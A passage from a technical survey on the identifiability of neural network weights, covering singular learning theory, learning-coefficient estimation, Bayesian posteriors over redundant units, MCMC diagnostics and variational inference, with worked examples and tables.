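The two terms nearly cancel, so the output never exceeds 1/k in absolute value. Between the two creases, however, only one unit is active and the slope is k². For k = 10, the output stays within 0.1 of zero but has a slope of 100 in a wedge at most 0.001 wide. The network has two creases and two units, so each unit must produce one crease. The gradient jumps by about 100 at each crease, which requires an input or output weight of at least 10. As k grows, the function approaches zero, but every weight setting that produces it moves further from the all-zero weights.

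*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves the general theorem mentioned earlier, which extends this to other activations and any depth. For a given architecture, bounded weights imply a bounded slope. So if a sequence of functions shrinks towards zero while their slopes grow without limit, their weights must also grow without limit.

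They also show that a best-fitting network may not exist. Take the target 1 − tanh²(x), which is the derivative of tanh, and the two-unit network

(c/2)·tanh(x + 1/c) − (c/2)·tanh(x − 1/c).

Its largest error is about 1/(3c²). Output weights of ±5 give an error of 0.0033, and output weights of ±50 give 0.000033. No two-unit tanh network matches the target exactly, because the target has double poles and tanh has only simple ones. Better fits therefore require ever larger weights. Petersen and colleagues prove that under mean squared error, targets without a best fit exist for every activation in common use. When error is measured by its largest value over a bounded region, such targets exist for the common activations other than ReLU and its parametric variant. If ReLU networks with one hidden layer of a fixed size can approximate a target arbitrarily closely on such a region, one of them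 computes it exactly. Whether this holds for deeper ReLU networks is mostly open.

In classical statistics, an estimated function can therefore converge to the true one while the estimated weights do not converge. Restricting the weights to a bounded region prevents them from growing without limit, but Berner and colleagues show that redundant units cause instability even among moderate weights. Suppose two units both compute max(0, x₁) with output weight 1. Adding a tiny multiple of max(0, x₂) to the function requires one of the units to respond to x₂ instead of x₁, so its weight on x₁ must change from 1 to 0, however small the added term is.

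They prove a positive result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, under three conditions:

1. In each unit, the largest input weight and the largest output weight have the same absolute value.
2. No two units have input weights that point in the same direction.
3. The last two input weights of every unit are positive.

Suppose the gradients of two such functions differ by at most ε everywhere. Then for any permitted weights that produce the first function, there are permitted weights that produce the second and differ from them by at most 4√ε each. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.04. The conditions do not limit what a network can represent if we add two constant inputs, 1 and −1, and one more hidden unit.

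The theorem requires the gradients to be close, but regression data usually consist of outputs only. A sample could easily contain no points in a wedge 0.001 wide. A small prediction error is therefore not enough to apply the bound.

In *Expand-and-Cluster* (2024), Martinelli and colleagues worked in more favourable conditions and recovered the weights of trained networks from their outputs. They trained several larger networks to imitate each target network, then grouped hidden units with similar input weights. Groups that recurred across the imitating networks corresponded to units of the target. The recovered layers had less than 10 per cent more units than the originals. In such experiments, researchers can query the target without noise at as many inputs as they like, so success does not show that a fixed, noisy data set would determine the weights.

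### How wide do the intervals become?

Practical-identifiability analysis applies these ideas to fitted models. Wang and Hao define a model's parameters as practically identifiable if small changes in the data cause only proportionally small changes in the estimates. They prove that this holds if and only if the Fisher matrix is invertible. When the matrix is singular, they add a penalty that acts only on the directions that the data do not constrain. This makes the matrix invertible without affecting the other directions, but the new eigenvalues equal the chosen penalty, as in the damped example.

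They fitted networks with one hidden layer to a sine curve. With tanh units, every unit passed the column test. But as they added units, a smaller share of the eigenvalues exceeded the threshold they had chosen, and the uncertainty in the fitted curve grew. So the weights were identified in principle, but the data determined them poorly.

With 40 ReLU units, their test classified some units as identifiable. This result is hard to interpret, because a ReLU unit's rescaling symmetry should make its input weight, bias and output weight all fail the column test if they are nonzero and free to vary. Positive values would need another explanation, such as a fixed weight or rounding error.

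A threshold for small eigenvalues also depends on the units of measurement. If we record an input in millimetres instead of metres, its column in J becomes 1,000 times larger, which can raise an eigenvalue by a factor of up to a million without changing the information in the data.

Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto computed an interval for each weight in various small networks. They report half the interval's width as a percentage of the estimate, so an interval of ±100 per cent just reaches zero. The table shows some of the tanh networks they fitted to the 2,500 oscillator measurements. The training error is a percentage of the data's range.

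| Hidden units | Weights | Training error | Median interval | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 | 1.62% | ±9% | ±324% |
| 6 | 32 | 1.04% | ±19% | ±381% |
| 8 | 42 | 0.68% | ±125% | ±12,700% |
| 10 | 52 | 0.49% | ±132% | ±3,090% |
| 12 | 62 | 0.59% | ±320% | ±728,000% |
| 6, then 2 in a second layer | 38 | 15.87% | ±12,100% | ±1,600,000% |

They chose the network with six units, based on its fit, its size and the width of its intervals. Four of its 32 weights still had intervals wider than ±100 per cent. Three of these were the bias (±163 per cent) and both output weights (±381 per cent each) of the same hidden unit. One of those output weights had an estimate of 0.206 and an interval from about −0.58 to 0.99. The bias of another unit had an interval of only ±1.5 per cent.

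The variety of the data mattered more than the amount. In a second oscillator model, the network replaced only one of the two equations. In an epidemic model, the network represented a transmission rate that changed over time, and the data included only the number of infected people.

| Model | Data | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, 33 weights | 1,000 measurements from one trajectory | ±881% |
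| Oscillator, 33 weights | 1,000 measurements from two trajectories | ±278% |
| Oscillator, after removing weak weights | 1,000 measurements from two trajectories | ±84% |
| Epidemic, 8 parameters | 60 measurements of one outbreak | ±1,757% |
| Epidemic, 8 parameters | 80 measurements of one outbreak, over a longer period | ±474% |
| Epidemic, 8 parameters | 40 measurements from each of two outbreaks | ±17% |

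Eighty measurements split between two outbreaks gave far narrower intervals than 80 measurements of a single outbreak. Different starting conditions take the system through different states, which adds rows to J that point in new directions.

These widths are rough because they come from a linear approximation around the fitted weights, which is unlikely to hold across an interval of ±881 per cent. The oscillator data had no noise, so the scale of those intervals depends on the error variance assumed in the analysis. The researchers obtained the ±84 per cent figure after removing weights that were both small and poorly determined. The intervals for the remaining weights are calculated as if the removed weights were exactly zero, and they do not account for the use of the same data to choose which weights to remove.

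For larger networks, the researchers could not compute intervals this way. One baseline, for a model of two interacting species, had 630 parameters and 60 noisy observations, so the data left at least 570 directions in weight space unconstrained. The researchers instead used a bootstrap, refitting the model to many simulated data sets. A bootstrap always produces finite intervals, but for unidentified weights the width of those intervals can depend on where each refit starts.

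The epidemic model shows that poor identification can extend beyond the weights to the function. A conventional baseline with 34 parameters reproduced the number of infected people with an error of at most 1.10 per cent, but its error for the transmission rate was 20.35 per cent. The 8-parameter model fitted to the same data recovered the transmission rate to within 0.16 per cent. The two models also differed in optimisation method, so having fewer parameters may not explain the whole difference.

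## How does large-sample theory change when the weights are not identified?

The classical theorems rely on a quadratic approximation that fails when the weights are not identified. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, sets out a replacement called singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian inference with many observations. It replaces the number of parameters with a measure of how much of the weight space gives nearly the right function.

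### The volume of nearly optimal weights

For regression with true function f* and noise variance σ², let

K(θ) = E[(f_θ(x) − f*(x))²] / (2σ²).

K(θ) is how much lower the average log-likelihood per observation is under the weights θ than under the truth. The optimal weights are those with K(θ) = 0. In the two-weight model y = a·b·x + noise, they form a hyperbola if the true value of ab is 2 and the two coordinate axes if it is 0.

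Now choose a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of the weights with K(θ) < ε. Watanabe's theory shows that as ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant. We call the rational number λ the learning coefficient and the whole number m its multiplicity. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty λ used earlier.) In a regular model with d parameters, the nearly optimal region is an ellipsoid whose widths all shrink like √ε, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Singular models usually have a smaller λ, because their nearly optimal regions are larger. Halving a small tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ, so λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that are twice as accurate, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain.

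The theorem requires a bounded weight space and a likelihood that is analytic in the weights, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Tanh networks satisfy the second condition, but ReLU networks in general do not.

In the two-weight model, K is half the squared error in the slope, so K < ε when the slope is within δ = √(2ε) of its true value. Suppose the prior is uniform on the square where a and b both lie between −2 and 2. The table gives the share of the square where K < ε. For comparison, the last row shows a regular model with two uncorrelated inputs and true slopes of zero.

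| Model | Share for δ = 0.01 | Share for δ = 0.0001 | Reduction | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abx, true product 2 | 0.17% | 0.0017% | 100-fold | ½ | 1 |
| abx, true product 0 | 1.7% | 0.029% | 60-fold | ½ | 2 |
| ax₁ + bx₂ | 0.0020% | 0.00000020% | 10,000-fold | 1 | 1 |

Cutting δ by a factor of 100 cuts ε by a factor of 10,000. When the product is 2, the nearly optimal weights form a strip along the hyperbola, and only the strip's width shrinks as δ falls. When the product is 0, they form a cross whose arms widen towards the origin. The area of the cross is 4δ(1 + log(4/δ)), and the logarithm produces the multiplicity of 2.

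### Calculating the learning coefficient

For more complicated models, we can find λ by changing coordinates. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that a finite set of coordinate patches covers the nearly optimal weights, and that in each patch K is a product of even powers,

u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · … · u_d^(2k_d),

apart from a smooth positive factor that does not affect λ. The change of coordinates also multiplies the prior density by a product |u₁|^(h₁) · … · |u_d|^(h_d). Each coordinate that appears in K gives a ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest ratio in any patch is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that share it.

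If the true product is 0, K = a²b²/2 already has the required form. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so both ratios are ½, which gives λ = ½ and m = 2. If the true product is 2, we can use u = ab − 2 and b as coordinates. Then K = u²/2 involves only u, so λ = ½ and m = 1. For the regular model, K = (a² + b²)/2. Substituting a = r and b = rs turns this into r²(1 + s²)/2 and multiplies the prior density by |r|, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

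A tanh unit v·tanh(wx) fitted to pure noise has the same coefficient and multiplicity as the two-weight model with product 0, because its output is close to vwx near the origin. In the earlier model y = θ³x + noise, K is proportional to θ⁶ when the true θ is 0, so λ is 1/6 instead of 1/2.

Watanabe gives a three-parameter neural network example in which K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Substituting c = ab(bt − 1) turns K into a²b⁴(1 + t²) and multiplies the prior density by |ab²|. Adding one to a variable's exponent in |ab²| and dividing by its exponent in K gives a ratio of (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (2 + 1)/4 = ¾ for b. No other coordinate patch gives a smaller ratio, so λ = ¾, half the value for a regular model with three parameters.

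Finding such coordinates is impractical for most large models. According to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), mathematicians have derived exact learning coefficients for models including certain mixture models, Bayesian networks, small perceptrons and deep linear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and analytic activations.

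### The Bayesian free energy

Bayesian model comparison uses the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Its negative logarithm is the free energy F, and a lower F means more support for the model. Let L_n(θ) be the average negative log-likelihood over n observations, θ₀ any optimal weights, and φ the prior density. Then

F = nL_n(θ₀) − log ∫ exp(−nK_n(θ)) φ(θ) dθ,

where K_n(θ) = L_n(θ) − L_n(θ₀) is the sample version of K. Replacing K_n with K changes F only by a random amount that does not grow with n. The integrand then depends on the weights only through K, so we can group together all weights with the same value of K:

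∫ exp(−nK(θ)) φ(θ) dθ = ∫ exp(−nt) V′(t) dt.

For small t, V′(t) is proportional to t^(λ−1)(−log t)^(m−1) to leading order. Substituting t = s/n takes a factor of n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) out of the integral, and what is left approaches a constant. Taking the negative logarithm gives

F = nL_n(θ₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that does not grow.

With n observations, the likelihood strongly penalises weights for which K is much larger than 1/n, so the complexity penalty is approximately −log V(1/n). In a regular model, this penalty is (d/2) log n.

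| Model with two parameters | Penalty for n = 1,000 | Penalty for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| abx, true product 2 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| abx, true product 0 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

These figures leave out the random term, which can be as large as the differences between them.

### What replaces BIC and AIC?

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on the scale of F, is nL_n(θ̂) + (d/2) log n, where θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate. If a network has redundant units, the penalty (d/2) log n counts weights that the data cannot determine. The first term is also a poor substitute for nL_n(θ₀), because the best-fitting weights of a singular model can fit the noise much more closely than those of a regular model. This closer fit to noise also changes the distribution of likelihood-ratio statistics.

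The correct λ depends on the unknown true function, so we cannot just put it into the formula. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research* (2024) describes a singular BIC that uses an estimate of λ instead of d/2. Another approach, from Mathias Drton, is to choose a model with BIC, calculate every candidate's λ as if that model were true, and choose again, repeating until the choice stops changing.

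Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) avoids calculating λ. It uses a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power β below 1 and so spreads the weights more widely. Under this posterior, the average of nL_n(θ) is about nL_n(θ₀) + λ/β. Setting β = 1/log n makes the second term λ log n, as in the free energy. WBIC is the average at this β, which we can compute from simulated draws without knowing the true function. It does not reproduce the log log n term, and in some models it has a random error that grows like the square root of log n.

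Watanabe tested WBIC on linear networks with six inputs, six outputs and one hidden layer. The true function needed three hidden units, and WBIC selected three for each of 100 data sets of 500 observations. Comparing the average of nL_n(θ) at two values of β also gave estimates of λ.

| Hidden units | Weights | d/2 | True λ | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
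| 4 | 48 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 72 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 |

With three units, changes of basis in the hidden layer account for 9 of the 36 directions in weight space, and λ is half of the remaining 27, or 13.5. Doubling the number of units raises BIC's penalty by 112 but λ log n by only 22.

The learning coefficient λ also determines how well a Bayesian model predicts. Levine notes that if we average predictions over the posterior, the expected loss on a new observation exceeds the minimum by about λ/n. For a regular model, the excess is d/(2n). The training loss is lower than the loss on new data, and *Dead Directions* (2026) gives the expected gap as 2ν/n, where ν is a second constant called the singular fluctuation.

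The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates the loss on new data by adding d/n to the training loss of the best-fitting weights. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) instead sums the variance of each observation's log-likelihood across posterior draws, divides by n, and adds the result to the training loss of the averaged prediction. Moving along the hyperbola in the two-weight model does not change any observation's likelihood, so it adds nothing to the variance. When the true product is 2, WAIC therefore adds about 1/n, whereas AIC adds 2/n. On average, WAIC matches the expected loss on new data with an error of order 1/n².

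WAIC uses draws from the ordinary posterior and WBIC uses draws from the tempered one. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) derives a large-sample relation between the two criteria.

Smaller penalties make it easier to choose a large network. In Watanabe's view, this helps prediction when no finite network is exactly true, but hinders finding the true number of units. Watanabe recommends Jeffreys' prior for finding that number. Its density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher matrix's determinant, so it is zero wherever the matrix is singular, which raises λ to at least d/2. λ therefore depends on the prior as well as on the network and the true function.

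### Estimates for trained networks

To study a particular trained network, Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient. It uses the same volume law, but counts only weights in a small ball around the trained weights θ̂. They estimate it with

nβ × (average of L_n(θ) over draws near θ̂, minus L_n(θ̂)).

The draws come from a tempered posterior with an added pull towards θ̂. The researchers generate them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes small gradient steps on random batches of data and adds normal noise at each step. The user must choose the temperature, the strength of the pull, the step size and the number of steps.

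*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) examined these sampling choices in the language model Pythia-1B. It covered the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks at 154 points in training, on a task of closing nested brackets. Standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the prior.

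The sampler had also not settled. In 90.5 per cent of the runs on single components, the average loss was higher in the second half of the retained draws than in the first. Using only the retained draws instead of the whole run nearly doubled a typical estimate, but the ranking of the components hardly changed.

Ji and colleagues then restricted the draws to weights that preserved the predictions. Close to the trained weights, the Fisher matrix predicted the average loss to within 0.04 per cent. If the loss is exactly quadratic, an eigenvalue μ of this matrix contributes

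½ · τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

to the estimate, where τ = nβ and r is the standard deviation that the pull allows. A direction counts as almost ½ if μ is much larger than 1/(τr²), and as almost nothing if μ is much smaller. If the eigenvalues fell into two clear groups, zero and well above zero, the total would level off at half the rank of the matrix. In Pythia-1B there was no gap between small and large eigenvalues. When τr² rose from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the estimate grew roughly sixteenfold. Its value therefore depends heavily on the settings, and near the trained weights it contains little information beyond the Fisher eigenvalues.

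Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the coefficient for whole Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They had no true values for comparison, so they checked the estimates against how far the weights could be compressed. In theory, the number of bits per weight needed to keep the loss within a fixed tolerance grows in proportion to λ/d. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5. Over selected ranges of training checkpoints, a linear fit between the number of levels at that point and the estimated coefficient had an R² of at least 0.98. However, both quantities tend to rise during training, so the high R² is weaker evidence than it may seem.

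The estimates use nβ = 30 because the theoretically justified choice, β = 1/log n, did not give stable results. The main stated limitations are sensitivity to such settings and a likely gap between estimated and true values.

Deep linear networks allow a direct check because their coefficients are known. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on linear networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights. Every sampler had a step size at which its average error was close to zero, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at such step sizes. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

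The errors also depended on where in weight space the sampler started. At the most degenerate optimal weights, plain SGLD's estimates were too low. At more typical optimal weights, plain SGLD was accurate and the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high. The researchers could choose a good step size because they knew the true value. In a nonlinear network, plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong value with no sign of the error.

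Standard convergence theorems do not apply because they assume that the gradient of the log-posterior grows no faster than linearly. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this assumption fails for two or more layers. Even the two-weight model violates it, since its loss contains the degree-4 term a²b².

Lau and colleagues had earlier estimated the coefficient accurately for linear networks of up to 100 million weights. They also trained the image classifier ResNet18 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. They did not know the true coefficients for ResNet18, so they interpreted only the differences between similar models.

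### Does the theory apply to networks trained by gradient descent?

The formula λ/n describes predictions averaged over a posterior. Engineers usually train a single network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and Levine notes that the theory does not apply directly to SGD. SGD and the posterior can favour different weights. In the two-weight model with true product 0, the posterior gradually concentrates around the origin, where the multiplicity is 2. Gradient flow that starts at (2, 1) keeps a² − b² equal to 3, so with a fitted slope of 0 it ends at (√3, 0).

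*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that the random batches in SGD can make it sample approximately from a posterior when the learning rate is constant and suitably chosen. But this analysis assumes that the weights settle into a distribution centred on one optimum, which does not fit a network with connected sets of optimal weights. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) still listed the relation between SGD and the posterior as an open problem.

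Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, account for the degeneracy by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. For reasonable training settings, they find that the weights settle locally into a tempered posterior, adjusted for how accessible each region is. Experiments on several models and data sets support this. The result is local, so it does not establish that SGD reaches the region a full posterior would favour.

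*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies training on a fixed data set in the limit of a small learning rate, rather than in the limit of many observations. Its results concern the singularities of the training loss, whereas Watanabe's λ comes from the expected loss on new data. The paper notes that networks with non-analytic activations would need a separate theory.

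A second objection is that λ and m describe a limit that real data sets may not reach. Suppose the true product in the two-weight model is 0.01. Since this is not zero, m = 1. But with 1,000 observations the standard error of the slope is 0.032, so the data look much as they would if the product were 0. At that sample size, the formula with m = 2 is more accurate. The formula with m = 1 becomes accurate only when n is well above 10,000. Similarly, a hidden unit with a tiny effect can add its full contribution to λ while having almost no influence on a sample of realistic size.

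Concentration around the origin can also be slow. A million observations give the slope to a precision of 0.001. With a true product of 0 and a uniform prior on the square from −2 to 2, only about 36 per cent of the weight pairs with a slope error below 0.001 have both a and b within 0.1 of zero.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) addresses this problem with a finite-sample version of the theory. It combines Watanabe's approach with PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the expected error of predictions drawn from a posterior. Like the original theory, it applies to a distribution over weights, not to a single network trained by SGD.

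## What does a Bayesian posterior over the weights measure?

With more data, a posterior over a network's weights concentrates on the settings that produce the true function. How it spreads over those settings depends on the prior and the geometry of weight space, and more data do not reduce that spread.

### The posterior with unlimited data

In the two-weight model y = abx + ε, suppose the true product ab is 2 and the weights a and b have independent normal priors with mean zero and variance τ². With unlimited data, the posterior lies entirely on the hyperbola ab = 2, with half of its probability on the branch where both weights are positive and half on the branch where both are negative.

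To find the distribution along the positive branch, write a = √s·eᵗ and b = √s·e⁻ᵗ. Here s is the product ab, and t measures how unbalanced the two weights are. A small area da·db equals ds·dt, so the change of variables adds no factor, and the prior density is proportional to exp(−(s/τ²)·cosh 2t). The data fix s at 2, which leaves

density of t ∝ exp(−(2/τ²)·cosh 2t).

The number of observations, n, does not appear in this formula. For τ² = 1, the weight a has a mean of 1.49 and a standard deviation of 0.49 on the positive branch, even after infinitely many observations. The standard deviation of the product is about 1/√n, which goes to zero as n grows.

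Predictions depend only on the product. For any Bayesian model of this kind, the variance of a new outcome y at input x splits into two parts:

Var(y) = E[Var(y given the weights)] + Var(f_θ(x)).

The first part is noise in the outcomes. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right function and is about x²/n here. Rügamer proposes a measure that also counts uncertainty about the weights, namely the sum of their posterior variances. In the example, this sum stays at about 4.91 when we include both branches.

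The sum of the weights' posterior variances can be above zero solely because a network's units can be reordered. Suppose a network has two units with output weights 3 and 1, and the posterior gives equal probability to the two orderings. Each output weight then has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the two are perfectly negatively correlated, but every draw from the posterior gives the same function.

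### How redundant units share the work

Redundant units add continuous uncertainty. Rügamer studies it in networks with p inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases. Let ω* be the p + 1 weights into and out of one unit of the true network. A larger network can replace this unit with two copies whose weights are √c₁·ω* and √c₂·ω*, where c₁ + c₂ = 1. Each copy's input and output weights are both scaled, so the two copies supply fractions c₁ and c₂ of the original unit's contribution to the output.

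For example, 2·max(0, 2x) can be split into 1·max(0, x) + √3·max(0, √3x), with shares of ¼ and ¾. Both forms equal 4·max(0, x), so the likelihood does not depend on the split. The squared weights also sum to 8 in both forms, so a normal prior with equal variances has the same density at every split.

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, derived a distribution for the shares, which Rügamer uses to calculate the mean and covariance of the weights. The derivation has three steps:

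1. In a space of p + 1 dimensions, the volume at distance r from the origin grows like rᵖ, so a copy scaled by r = √c receives a factor rᵖ.
2. The prior's exponential factor is constant because the squared scales sum to 1.
3. Changing variables from r to c turns each factor into c^(α−1), with α = (p + 1)/2.

The result is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1, with every parameter equal to α. For two copies, each share follows the Beta(α, α) distribution.

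With p = 5 inputs, α is 3. If there are two copies, each copy's share follows a Beta(3, 3) distribution, which has a mean of ½ and a variance of 1/28. The share lies between 0.15 and 0.85 with 95 per cent probability. If the original output weight is 2, each copy's output weight has a mean of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.28, however much data we have.

| Copies of one unit (p = 5) | Mean share | Standard deviation of share | Mean of √c | Standard deviation of √c |
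|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Each weight gets smaller as the number of copies grows, but its uncertainty relative to its size increases.

The derivation has a gap because the set of possible splits has zero volume. We can condition on it only as a limit of thin neighbourhoods, and neighbourhoods of different shapes give different distributions. Rügamer defines the distribution using a tube of uniform width, but the factor rᵖ comes from a neighbourhood that widens in proportion to r, like a narrow cone. For two copies, the set of splits is a quarter circle, and a tube of uniform width would make every angle equally likely, so the share would follow Beta(½, ½), with a variance of 1/8 for any number of inputs. In the actual posterior, the likelihood determines the shape of the neighbourhood, so we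 need experiments to check whether the Dirichlet distribution describes the posterior split well.

Rügamer generated data from a network with five inputs and five hidden units, then fitted networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 hidden units to between 64 and 16,384 observations. Each Markov chain started from weights found by ordinary penalised training. In each posterior draw, Rügamer matched every hidden unit to the true unit with the most similar input direction and calculated its share. For groups of 2 to 14 copies, the shares closely followed the Dirichlet prediction with α = 3. The mean and mean square of the copies' scales also matched their predicted values, and the match became closer as the number of observations increased.

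Predictions were much less sensitive to the extra units. With 2,048 observations, the test error of the averaged predictions was between 0.201 and 0.204 at all four widths. With 64 observations, it ranged from 0.220 for five units to 0.299 for 40.

These results support the Dirichlet distribution near the weights where the chains started, but do not establish how much of the posterior lies there. For instance, a redundant unit can also have an output weight of zero and arbitrary input weights. Penalised training would shrink those input weights to zero, but a posterior with a fixed prior leaves them spread out. Kobialka and colleagues note that their analysis is local and does not determine the full posterior distribution of a weight.

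### Does the prior fix the scale of each unit?

If the network has exactly as many units as the true function needs, no splitting is possible. Rügamer states that the posterior then converges to equal point masses at the M! reorderings of a single setting of the weights, arguing that the penalty removes the rescaling symmetry. Among all rescalings of a ReLU unit, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the input weights and the output weight have the same overall size, so the penalised optimum must have this balance.

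That is correct for the optimum but not for the posterior. The likelihood is constant along each rescaling curve, and a fixed prior does not become stronger as n grows. In the two-weight model, the optimum approaches (√2, √2) or (−√2, −√2), while the posterior standard deviation of a stays at 0.49 on each branch. Uncertainty about the weights also remains in the limit for a deep linear network, one of Rügamer's own examples.

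An identity from Kobialka and colleagues extends the objection to ReLU networks without biases. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weights of two adjacent layers, with d₁ and d₂ entries. If we multiply each weight in a layer by the corresponding derivative of the log-likelihood and add up the results, the rescaling symmetry guarantees the same total for both layers. Combining this with integration by parts over the posterior gives

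E‖W₁‖² − E‖W₂‖² = τ²(d₁ − d₂),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of squared weights in a layer. The identity holds for any number of observations. With five inputs, five hidden units and one output, d₁ is 25 and d₂ is 5, so the squared input weights exceed the squared output weights by 20τ² on average. At balanced weights the two sums would be equal. The posterior therefore cannot converge to point masses at balanced weights while τ² stays fixed.

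For the posterior to concentrate into point masses, the prior variance would have to shrink as n grows, but slowly enough that the prior does not distort the function. In the two-weight model, the prior lowers the product at the posterior's peak by 1/(nτ²). So τ² must approach zero while nτ² goes to infinity, as it does when τ² = 1/√n. The table shows the trade-off for 10,000 observations, where the standard error of the product is 0.01.

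| Prior variance τ² | Standard deviation of a on one branch | Reduction in the fitted product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A prior that allows only balanced weights would also work. In the five-unit experiments, Rügamer reports that the variance within a single ordering vanished as n increased. Under a fixed prior, this variance cannot vanish completely, but a narrow prior, or chains that moved little along the rescaling curves, could make what remains hard to detect.

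### Markov chains and their diagnostics

Researchers usually explore a network's posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates a sequence, or chain, of weight settings by small random moves. Rügamer argues that a single chain will almost surely stay near one ordering of the units under two assumptions: reordering the units before a step has the same effect as reordering them afterwards, and the step size does not change abruptly between nearby weights.

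This cannot be true of a sampler that eventually explores the whole posterior, because it must visit every ordering of the units. Fresh random noise at each step also breaks the first assumption, since the noise is not reordered along with the units. The experiments are better evidence. Rügamer tracked the order of the units with the No-U-Turn Sampler, which makes long moves guided by gradients, and with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Both averaged less than one change of order per chain.

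Staying near one ordering does not harm predictions, because all orderings give the same predictions, but it makes convergence checks misleading. The standard diagnostic, R̂, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and a value near 1 suggests that the chains have converged. Suppose one chain samples the positive branch of the two-weight model perfectly and another does the same for the negative branch. Their means for a are 1.49 and −1.49, and the variance within each chain is 0.24, so R̂ is about 4.4 for a but about 1 for the product ab.

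Rügamer found the same pattern in a network with 40 hidden units, eight times as many as it needed. R̂ for the weights stayed high although the predictions had converged, and correcting for the variation due to splitting gave a more accurate assessment of convergence. In a related experiment, the number of observations rose in stages from 64 to 16,384. Uncertainty about the weights hardly changed, while uncertainty about the function fell below a preset target at the fifth stage. Data collection might never have ended if the rule had been to continue until the weights were known precisely.

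Redundant units also affect methods that rank weights by importance. Elastic weight consolidation trains a network on one task, then discourages changes to weights that seem important for that task while the network learns another. In a network with 20 hidden units where five would be enough, Rügamer found that the usual importance scores were about seven times too large for groups of equivalent units. Correcting the scores reduced the error on the second task by about 0.125.

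Extra units do not necessarily make sampling harder. Kobialka and colleagues drew up to 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 separate chains. The chains stayed in distinct regions in small networks, but the distributions of individual weights became smoother and closer to the prior in larger ones. Averaged predictions stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains in both a fully connected and a convolutional network.

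They suggest that width may help partly because the sampler gets no gradient from the data when every hidden unit in a ReLU network is inactive, which is less likely in a wider network. For one positive input and symmetrically distributed input weights, the probability that all M hidden units are inactive is 2^(−M), which is 25 per cent for two units and 0.1 per cent for ten.

### Variational approximations

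Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. The most common choice, called mean-field, gives every weight its own independent normal distribution. In the two-weight model, independent normals cannot follow the hyperbola. Changing a while b stays fixed changes their product, so the likelihood forces both distributions to be narrow. With 1,000 observations, the approximation centered at (√2, √2) has a standard deviation of about 0.022 for a, compared with 0.49 for the true posterior on that branch alone.

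The narrow fit also makes the penalty for keeping the unit too large. Variational inference maximises a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and this bound includes a penalty for each weight that the approximation confines to a narrow range. Here the penalty grows like log n, or 6.9 for 1,000 observations, whereas the correct complexity penalty grows like ½ log n, or 3.5. Switching the unit off avoids part of the penalty, because only one weight has to stay near zero and the other can return to its prior. The method can therefore drop units that exact inference would keep, which makes the fitted function too simple.

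*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) attributes part of the underfitting in variational inference to the invariances of over-parameterised models, and shows their harmful effect in a linear regression with redundant parameters. Underfitting is worst for large models and small data sets.

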